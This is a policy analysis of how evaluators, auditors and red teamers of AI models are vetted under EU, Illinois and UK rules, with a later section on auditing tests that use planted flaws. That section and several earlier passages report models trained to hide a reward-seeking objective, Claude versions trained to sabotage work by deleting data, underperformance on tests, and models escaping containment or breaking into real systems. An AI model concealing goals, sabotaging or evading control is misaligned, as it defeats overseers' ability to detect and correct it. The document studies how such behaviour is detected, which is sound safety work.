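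Article 31 covers notified bodies, which check certain high-risk systems against the Act's requirements before the systems go on sale. A notified body must have enough staff with knowledge and experience of the relevant AI systems, and must be competent to judge any work it subcontracts. A national authority assesses the body before it can start work and monitors it afterwards, much as accreditors do with organisations that certify people.

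| Who needs competence | What they need | Who decides whether they have it |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluators of general-purpose models | Expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluation | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office |
| Overseers of high-risk systems | Necessary competence, training and authority | The organisation that uses the system |
| Notified bodies | Staff with relevant knowledge and experience | A national authority |
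| Scientific panel and the Commission's own evaluators | Scientific or technical expertise, and independence from developers | The Commission |

An organisation that checks a face-recognition system as a notified body needs official approval, while one that tests whether an advanced model could help build a biological weapon does not. This is partly because product safety law already had a system for approving notified bodies, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities is new.

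The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most of the rules on high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 move that date to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### How the Commission chose its own experts

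The Commission has a scientific panel of independent experts to advise it on general-purpose models and warn it of systemic risks. Under Article 92, it can also appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf. These appointees must meet the same basic criteria of expertise and independence as panel members.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required a PhD or equivalent experience, and also professional experience and "proven scientific impact" in research on AI or its effects. Applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or measuring the computing power used in training. They sent a CV, up to two pages on their motivation and a declaration of interests. The call describes no interview or practical test.

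An AI system can write a good motivation letter, so the CV and publications were presumably more informative. Scientific impact is harder to fake than a list of papers because it depends on whether other researchers used the work. But impact takes time to accumulate, so it favours people who have been in the field longer. It may also come from work that has little to do with running a test.

Nationality also affects who gets a place. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 and calls for one to three members from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if qualified people apply. That reserves up to 30 places, one for each country. At least 48 members must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, including Britain and the United States. Every member must meet the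 criteria, but someone on the reserve list may be a stronger evaluator than someone on the panel. The Commission accepts this so that the countries the panel serves are fairly represented.

Panel members can't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any relevant interests from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rule guards against a serious conflict of interest, but it may also exclude some of the people with the most recent testing experience, because AI companies and their contractors do much of the testing of unreleased models.

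The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in universities, according to the Commission's page on the panel. Since a special meeting in October, members have helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. In late November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and on particular risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It is therefore too early to judge the selection of members by the panel's results.

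A scientific reputation is a reasonable basis for choosing advisers, who can discuss their views with 59 colleagues. It is weaker evidence that someone could run an Article 92 evaluation, which requires practical skill with the model. The Commission can choose people with suitable experience for each task, and could have them evaluate an older model as a trial first.

### A score for evaluators

The AI Office wants to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts were mostly positive but had questions and some concerns, and the AI Office says its views may change as the field develops. If it published the scores, they would be close to a credential, because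 a third party would be vouching for the evaluator. At present, the developer chooses the evaluator and vouches for it.

According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office selected the workshop's participants for their record of high-quality evaluations or their influence on AI governance. Some of them could later be scored under the system they helped design. Professions commonly let existing members set standards for newcomers, but established evaluators may favour criteria they already meet. The AI Office could guard against this by also consulting people who use evaluations without producing them, such as insurers.

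A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will consider embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The AI Office asks in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November, what additional qualifications these evaluators need, whether to sort them into public tiers and who could grade them. It also asks how to take account of confidential work, since an evaluator who has spent years testing unreleased models may have almost no public work and far fewer papers than someone less experienced.

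The AI Office could solve part of this problem itself by having specialists read the evaluators' reports it already receives from developers and grade the work directly. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes a precedent, a 2025 EU workshop where a network of evaluators peer-reviewed third-party assessments of models.

This would take staff with the right skills. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the Commission's AI safety unit. They also urged the Commission to recruit as AISI does, by approaching leading researchers directly, paying more than usual and hiring quickly.

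Even a skilled reader can grade only what is in a report. A clear account of sensible tests would get a good mark even if an AI system had written it or the evaluator had overlooked a danger. The AI Office could learn more by having two teams test the same model independently and comparing their findings, though both could still miss the same problem.

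## Illinois, Britain and the making of an AI auditing profession

The AI Office's proposed scores would rate the people who test AI models. A new Illinois law requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether a developer's safety claims and practices meet a rule or standard, but there is still no licence for this work.

### The audit duty in Illinois

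Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Act applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must be audited. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among these developers.

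From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

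Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the audit rules. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require auditors to read it on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's methods, list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature.

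Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Officials may therefore lack some of the evidence they need to judge the auditor's work.

California and New York have similar laws but require no audit. The laws only require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's bill once required an audit but lost that requirement during months of negotiation in which industry had a strong influence.

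Technology trade groups opposed the Illinois bill, although Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The groups argued that requiring audits was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, similarly complains that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to learn the work. That is plausible, since few firms would train staff for audits that nobody had to buy. But demand for audits will also attract poor auditors, so someone has to distinguish them from good ones.

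### Who decides that an auditor is competent?

Under the Act, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing technical experts in frontier model safety or hiring them as contractors. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, summarise this as a requirement for technical expertise, but the Act requires less. An accounting firm that had once hired two model testers for a different project would have the experience described, even if neither worked on this audit. The firm would still need to be competent to perform the audit as a whole, but the Act doesn't specify what evidence would demonstrate that.

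The Act names no licence, exam or accreditor, and no official approves the auditor in advance. The developer therefore makes the first judgement about competence when it chooses whom to hire, as it does with external evaluators in the EU. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to have the required audit, and up to $3 million for later violations, but the Act sets no penalty for the auditor. The Attorney General could presumably argue that an audit by an incompetent firm does not count. A court would then have to decide what competence means, perhaps years after the audit.

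The technical skill an auditor needs depends on what the audit has to establish. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the audit modest, because it checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. If a developer promises to test before every release whether its model can help with biological weapons, an experienced compliance auditor could look for dated records of the test and of the meeting where it was discussed. Some promises are too vague to check. The center gives the example of a company that says in its framework that it "may" ask outside experts for advice.

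But the same section of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers compliance with the whole section. If a developer announces that its model can't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor can't judge whether that is misleading without knowing whether the developer's test would have detected such an ability. This takes the same skill as evaluating a model. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor, especially a technically weak one, might check only that the developer's staff believed the claim and had some basis for it.

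The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, that phrase refers to a detailed published rulebook. AI safety has no equivalent. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that AI audits require harder judgements, such as whether a safeguard works, than the financial, privacy and security audits companies are used to. The state agency that administers the Act could issue guidance on what an adequate audit includes, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests. The same guidance could explain what evidence of competence the agency would find convincing.

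### Britain's plan for a profession

Britain is trying to establish the profession without first making audits compulsory. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers the broader field of AI assurance, which includes auditing and applies to everything from a bank's lending software to the most advanced models. The roadmap estimates that the field employs 12,500 people in Britain. Firms struggle to recruit people with the right skills. These may include machine learning, law and technical standards, but nobody has established the exact mix.

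The government considered three ways to improve quality. It could certify or register individual practitioners, certify procedures such as a test for bias, or accredit firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two. A certified procedure might imply that experts agree on a method when they do not, and it would be slow to update. Accreditation rules would have to fit assurance firms that offer very different services.

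Certifying individuals has a similar problem, since an exam also needs some agreement about what to test. The UK government accepts that setting up a regulated profession immediately would be premature. It wants a code of ethics and a skills framework first, followed by certification or registration, perhaps starting with auditors. This order is sensible because a professional exam normally starts from a job analysis, and the skills framework would provide much of the same information.

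In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to write these documents, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its members include the national accreditation body UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society. BCS gives the consortium an initial term of one year. BCS also lists what it should produce in that time:

- a skills and competencies framework
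- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration
- requirements for the information that clients should give to assurance firms
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules
- recommendations on how to develop the profession, including whether to certify or register its members

Neither the code nor the skills framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, about halfway through the year. BCS has continued to make the general case, and its deputy president, Emma Logan, called for the AI industry to "professionalise" at a conference in September (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

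One risk is that a register will appear before there is any good test of skill. BCS describes a professional register as a likely way for people to show that they follow the code of ethics. Clients might easily mistake a place on such a register for proof of competence, when it shows only that someone has promised to behave well. The register should state clearly which of the two it certifies. BCS also has an interest in the outcome. It had called for registration before the government chose it to lead the work, and professional bodies earn money from members and registrations. The involvement of UKAS and outside researchers should help to balance that interest.

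### The certificates already available

People can already buy AI auditing credentials. According to the roadmap, the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance was hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Some certifiers have accreditation from other countries for their older certificates, so the AI ones aren't necessarily worthless. But a British client has no familiar guarantee that an independent body has checked the exam.

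ISACA, an international association for IT auditors, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. It covers AI governance and risks, how organisations build and run AI systems, and techniques for auditing them. Candidates must already hold a recognised auditing or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own CISA, which normally requires five years of relevant work.

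The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a more general certificate, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. Candidates have just under three hours to answer 100 multiple-choice questions on AI law, risk management and the responsible development and use of AI. They need no previous experience. Both organisations have let candidates take these exams in a test centre or at home with a remote proctor.

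A leading AI system would very probably pass both. The questions draw on published laws, standards and professional guidance, which AI systems can recall well, and GPT-4 already beat the average human on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions in 2023. Suppose a candidate is told that a company retrained its recruitment software without repeating the bias test, and has to choose the best next step. In a real audit, however, the company might present the old bias test as current, and the auditor would have to notice that it predated the latest version of the software.

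ISACA's certificate is still better evidence than its exam alone, because candidates need experience to get it. A holder has probably planned audits, interviewed reluctant managers and looked for gaps in records. Neither certificate shows that its holder could examine the tests of an advanced model and tell whether the developer had run them badly, which is the skill most auditors are likely to lack.

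A third route is to assess organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which a company controls its use of AI. Certification bodies audit companies against it, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the rules for those bodies. They must make sure their audit teams understand AI and the client's use of it, and an accreditor can check how they do so. This is closer to what Illinois needs, because someone other than the paying client judges the auditor.

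A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI and gives little evidence of how dangerous a particular model is. A body that is good at these audits could check whether a developer has assigned responsibility for safety decisions and kept proper records, but it might have no one who could check whether a model deliberately underperformed on a test. Illinois could reasonably treat accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 as evidence that an auditor can assess a company's management of AI, and ask for separate evidence that it can assess the models themselves.

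### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed plan for auditing advanced AI. They want independent auditors to examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The auditors would have access to confidential information and would use four AI Assurance Levels to report how much confidence their findings deserve.

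Level 1 is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 2, auditors get more confidential information, rely less on the company's own claims and assess risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

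These levels would help keep readers from treating every audit as equally thorough. They would also make it easier to define competence, since checking a company's documents takes less skill than finding out whether it has falsified them. The annual audit in Illinois doesn't fit neatly on the scale. It gives auditors wide access, as at level 2, but mainly to answer the narrower question of whether the company followed the law and its own framework.

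An audit can also become outdated well before the next one is due. An Illinois report from March might be of little use in judging a model that the developer releases in May, even though no new audit is due until the following year. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

To maintain standards, they propose accrediting auditors at several levels, with endorsements for particular specialities. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would give final approval to its standards.

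| System | Who checks auditors before they start | What can happen after a bad audit |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audits of listed American companies | State boards license accountants, and the PCAOB registers firms | The PCAOB can fine or bar firms and individuals |
| Illinois's Act | The developer that hires the auditor | The Attorney General may be able to seek a penalty from the developer |
| Britain's plan | A voluntary register, perhaps followed by certification | Not yet settled |
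| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | An accreditation programme with tiers and specialities | The auditor of auditors can revoke accreditation |

The PCAOB's most useful way of judging competence is to have inspectors read the files of completed audits. In 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, they found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share across all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. But qualified accountants had led these audits, so the figure is strong evidence, of a kind no exam could have provided, that a licence does not guarantee good work.

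A body overseeing AI auditors would first need inspectors who could recognise a bad AI audit, and they would come from the same small pool as the auditors. Some of the scheme's supporters also have a stake in it. Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations might gain business from compulsory audits or help to shape the accreditation rules.

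### Auditors who cheated on their own tests

Accounting has nearly everything AI auditing lacks, including licences, codes of ethics, compulsory training and a powerful regulator. Accountants have still cheated on a large scale. In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the accounting firm EY $100 million, then the SEC's largest penalty against an audit firm. Between 2017 and 2021, 49 of EY's audit staff sent or received answers to ethics exams required for an accountant's licence. Hundreds more cheated on continuing education courses. EY also withheld evidence of the cheating from the SEC's investigators.

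KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019 to settle a case that included cheating on internal training tests. Some staff had shared answers, and others had changed a number in a test's web link to lower the pass mark. A few passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. More seriously, senior people at KPMG had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff had gone back over some of those audits to improve the paperwork. An inspector of AI audits would also have to keep its plans secret from the firms it inspects.

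AI has since made this kind of cheating easier. In February 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported that KPMG's Australian firm had fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat in an internal course on the use of AI. The partner had uploaded training material to an AI tool to get an answer. The firm had caught more than two dozen staff using AI to cheat in internal tests since July 2025.

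Cheating with a chatbot is less likely to be reported than sharing an answer key, because it doesn't require a colleague to take part. KPMG found these cases by monitoring its own systems, but it would have been much less likely to notice someone using a chatbot on a personal phone.

In-person entry exams are vulnerable too. In November 2026 the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam confessed to photographing the questions with a miniature camera, sending them to an AI system and reading the answers on a smartphone. He had missed only one of 160 questions in the first round. People online became suspicious after he revealed his scores in an interview, according to IANS's *Top scorer in tax accountant exam turns himself in over AI-assisted cheating* (2026). He said he had cheated the same way on an exam for certified public accountants. Someone who used the same equipment but deliberately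 got a fifth of the questions wrong would probably have passed unnoticed.

The cheating at EY and KPMG is good evidence against relying on a firm's internal tests. A firm bidding for an Illinois audit might report that all its staff had completed a course in AI safety, and the developer couldn't easily tell how many of them had learned anything from it. EY staff cheated on tests of ethics, which also suggests that a code of ethics will achieve little unless someone enforces it. Cheating on a training test doesn't prove that someone is a bad auditor, though. Many of the people at both firms had already passed demanding supervised exams, and may have seen the later courses as a tedious formality.

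### Strict rules and a shortage of auditors

Latham & Watkins expect Illinois's competence and independence rules to leave few qualified auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The ability to examine an advanced model and its tests is scarce, but people trained in accounting are not necessarily so. *Aspiring accountants face tougher odds as AI reshapes hiring* (Park, 2026) reports that 723 people in South Korea who had passed the accountancy exam had not yet registered for the practical training they need before they can practise.

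An accounting firm and a specialist group could share an audit, with the firm checking records and internal controls and the group examining the developer's tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, and the Illinois Act counts experience of contracting with experts towards competence. The accounting firm would still need at least one person who knew enough to choose a good subcontractor and question its conclusions, because otherwise the lead auditor would be signing for work they couldn't assess.

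The Act may also require fewer experts than talk of a missing profession suggests. If it covers ten developers and each audit takes eight people three months, the audits would need 20 full-time people over a year, or 80 if they all took place in the same three months. Britain's plan has to serve thousands of people who check ordinary business software, so very strict entry rules could do much more harm there.

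A strict rule on who may audit could still leave some developers without an auditor in the first year. Suppose a good auditor would find 70% of serious undisclosed breaches and a poor one 20%. If a strict rule admitted only good auditors, but there were enough of them for only half the developers, the audits would find 35% of all such breaches. If a lenient rule provided an auditor for every developer, but half the auditors were poor, the audits would find 45%.

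The lenient rule finds more breaches but makes a clean report less reliable. With the invented figures used here, 19% of developers with a clean report would have a serious breach under the lenient rule, compared with 11% under the strict one. The lenient rule is therefore more attractive if the main aim is to find problems, and the strict rule is more attractive if insurers, customers or regulators will rely on clean reports. A lenient system would need to warn readers that a clean report is weak evidence.

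Very strict rules can also make it harder to discipline auditors. If only two or three firms qualify, a regulator will hesitate to disqualify one of them, because its clients would struggle to find another auditor. Large companies already depend on four accounting firms for most of their audits, and EY kept auditing after its fine. A regulator can threaten expulsion more convincingly when other competent firms can take over the work.

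The best compromise is probably to reserve the strictest requirements for lead auditors. Illinois already requires a lead auditor to sign each report, so ten developers would need about ten lead auditors. Each could take a supervised practical exam, without AI, on real or realistic records from a developer, and then explain their conclusions to experienced examiners. An exam for ten or twenty people could be long and thorough, and it wouldn't need the large survey of practitioners that a mass certification requires. Junior auditors could qualify more easily and learn under the lead auditor's supervision. So that developers aren't left without an auditor, the state could let a firm without an examined lead auditor work for one year, provided the firm disclosed this in the published report.

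From 1 January 2029, the agency that administers the Act must produce an annual report, in which it can recommend amendments, including such a change. The first audits under the Act will probably date from 2028, so by 2029 the agency may have a few redacted audit reports from which to judge whether the auditors were competent.

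## Red teamers and evaluators: tests with planted flaws

To examine lead auditors, Illinois would need cases with known answers. One way to get them is to plant a flaw by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, then ask candidates to find out how it misbehaves. Researchers already do this to compare auditing methods. But developers mostly rely on other evidence when they choose people to attack and evaluate their models.

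### Choosing red teamers

An AI red teamer tries to make a model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as help with a weapon. Some red teamers are chosen for their expertise in other fields. When OpenAI set up a network of outside red teamers in 2023, it looked for people in fields such as chemistry, law and healthcare and did not require experience with AI. A chemist may not be skilled at attacking a model but can tell whether its instructions would work.

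Others get the work through their past results. Bug-reporting platforms such as HackerOne keep a record of each member's valid reports, and companies can limit a test to members with good records. Public contests such as HackAPrompt rank people by how well they get models to break their rules. A ranking is harder to fake than a CV, though AI agents can now do some of the work, as they can in hacking competitions. Contestants also know what to aim for, whereas someone evaluating a new model has to work out what might be wrong with it.

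Certificates for AI red teaming are newer. Sander Schulhoff, the creator of HackAPrompt, teaches a six-week course that prepares people for Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming* exam. OffSec opened the first exam dates for its certificate, the OSAI+, in July 2026. Its course takes 50 to 100 hours and costs at least $1,749, according to OffSec's *AI-300*.

OSAI+ candidates have 24 hours, with a remote proctor, to attack a simulated company that uses AI, and another 24 hours to submit a report. Eight of the ten machines carry points, and the other two have no deliberate weakness. The points OffSec lists imply that five machines have an AI-related weakness, worth 15 points each, and two have an ordinary one, worth 10 each. The server that controls the network is worth the last 5. The pass mark is 75 out of 100, so candidates have to break into at least four of the five AI-related machines to pass.

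The exam is the second exception to OffSec's ban on chatbots, after the OSEE. OffSec "strongly encourages" candidates to use AI and warns that the exam will be extremely hard without it. Candidates may use any tool but may not get help from other people. As with the OSEE, a pass is hard to interpret without knowing what a leading AI agent would score alone. The exam tests whether someone can break into systems built around AI models. A person could be excellent at that and still be unable to tell whether a model is hiding something from its developer.

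### Experts who mark answers or set the human score

Evaluators also hire specialists to mark a model's answers, or to take the same test to provide a human score for comparison. The companies that supply these specialists typically check CVs and degrees and set a sample task. Mercor, one of the best known, uses an AI system to interview applicants. Applicants can use AI to prepare the CV and do the sample task.

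A better check is whether the supposed experts know more than other people. Rein and colleagues did this in 2023 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject averaged 65%. Skilled people from other fields averaged 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. The researchers told the second group not to use AI, and the gap would have been harder to interpret if many had ignored the rule.

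Some people ignore such rules. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on a crowdsourcing site had used a language model for a summarising task. Many programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also used AI against instructions. Neither group was made up of vetted specialists. Such specialists may cheat less often, but they also have more to gain from finishing quickly when they are paid by the task.

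Secret AI use can make a dangerous model look safer. Suppose evaluators are testing a model that raises novices' success rate at planning a laboratory procedure from 20% to 40%. If 35% of the comparison group secretly use the same model, that group succeeds 27% of the time, and the measured benefit falls from 20 percentage points to 13. Experts who copy an AI system's answers similarly inflate human baselines, which raises the score a model has to beat before it causes concern.

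The main danger with markers is that they share the model's mistakes. A marker who asks an AI system whether an answer is correct may approve the tested model's errors. A second marker who does the same will agree, and the evaluator may take their agreement as a sign of quality.

Companies that collect ratings often mix in questions whose answers they already know. These catch careless people, but a chatbot will get most of them right. To catch someone who relies on a chatbot, a company needs questions that experts get right and current AI systems get wrong, and it would need new ones whenever a better model appeared. Screen recordings or a supervised room would be more dependable, though neither would help if the person wasn't an expert.

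### Why finding nothing proves little

Other people can check a danger that an evaluator reports. But if the evaluator finds none, the report can look the same whether they examined a safe model well or a dangerous one badly.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how easily a miss can go unnoticed. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during tests. It found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for the evaluation organisation METR.

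Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again, but no others as serious. The four incidents worked rather like planted flaws, since the searchers knew what a good method should find. But a method that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also designed the second search after learning what the first had missed.

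A record of clean reports can count slightly against an evaluator. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model in five has a serious hidden flaw, a skilled evaluator finds 80% of such flaws and a poor one finds 10%, and neither raises false alarms. The skilled evaluator will find nothing in 84% of models and the poor one in 98%, so the poor evaluator is about twice as likely to produce five clean reports in a row. A developer that prefers evaluators who seldom find anything will therefore tend to select poor ones.

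An evaluator's methods matter as much as the evaluator. The EU's Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying hard enough, with suitable tools and computing time, to bring out what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for models released in 2025, and recorded no disclosure for five of them. Without that information, a reader can't judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort by the testers.

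### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Even strong evaluators may be unable to settle whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it doesn't know about. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic lists several ways this conclusion could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

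In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

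The review was fairly light and rested entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues could check whether the argument was coherent and its evidence strong enough, but they could not run their own tests for hidden flaws. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

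Access has varied from one review to the next. For a review in March, METR (2026) received an unredacted report and other materials. In mid-October, according to the Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team, with company computers and desks. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over METR's risk analysis.

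With more access, METR could form a firmer opinion on some points, but readers could not check that opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

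Reviewers who admit this much uncertainty are probably more trustworthy than ones who don't, but candour is not a measure of skill. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control. An exam on established methods would therefore have little to cover. An exam with planted flaws avoids part of this difficulty, because examiners can mark whether a candidate found the flaw without first agreeing on how to look for it.

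### The search for a hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate an AI system's answers during training, even when users would not want the result. The model had learned that these programs gave higher ratings to answers with any of dozens of odd features, such as chocolate in a recipe. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

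Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams could study its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

Access probably explains much of the difference, since the training data contained direct clues. But with only one team in the restricted group, the experiment can't show whether that team failed for lack of access or lack of skill. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted one. An exam would have to give every candidate the same access, and the certificate would have to state what that access was, because an evaluator who can find a flaw using the training data may be much less useful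 to a developer that allows only conversation with the model.

### AI agents take the same test

Human teams can attempt each test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh any number of times, so researchers have used them to measure how well different auditing tools work. On the same hidden-objective test in 2025, an agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

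Anthropic reused this type of test in 2026 to evaluate natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into readable sentences. Agents with this tool found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents without it, according to the software company MindStudio. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the agents had different information about the model's training.

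*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, some models learned from sample conversations that demonstrated it, and others from invented documents that described it. All the models were also trained not to confess, using one of two methods. The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

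| Test | What the AI agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Chat, training data and tools for studying the model's internals | 13%, or 42% when agents pooled findings |
| Hidden objective, 2026 | With and without a tool that translates internal activity | 12–15%, and under 3% |
| All 56 AuditBench models | Chat only | 35.5% |
| All 56 AuditBench models | Best tool, which has a second AI system write many varied prompts | 58.0% |
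| The 28 AuditBench models trained on documents | New tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | About 83–91% |

The last row comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where agents without the tool scored only about 42–44% on the same models. These 28 models are the easier half. The best tool from Sheshadri and colleagues also found more than 80% of the flaws in them, but it helped much less with models trained on conversations.

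A certifier that tests only one kind of flaw could easily pass the wrong candidate, because the choice of flaw can change which of two auditors scores higher. In one comparison, an agent that could only chat recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, while an agent that also had summaries from an automated red-teaming program called Petri recognised it in 37. When the planted flaw was a tendency to defer to users, the first agent recognised it 17 times and the second 41 times.

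### What is left for the human auditor?

If an agent can find most of the planted flaws, a candidate with access to one may pass without contributing anything. An experiment at Anthropic suggests what a person can add. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model and summarised the results. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models and classified them all correctly.

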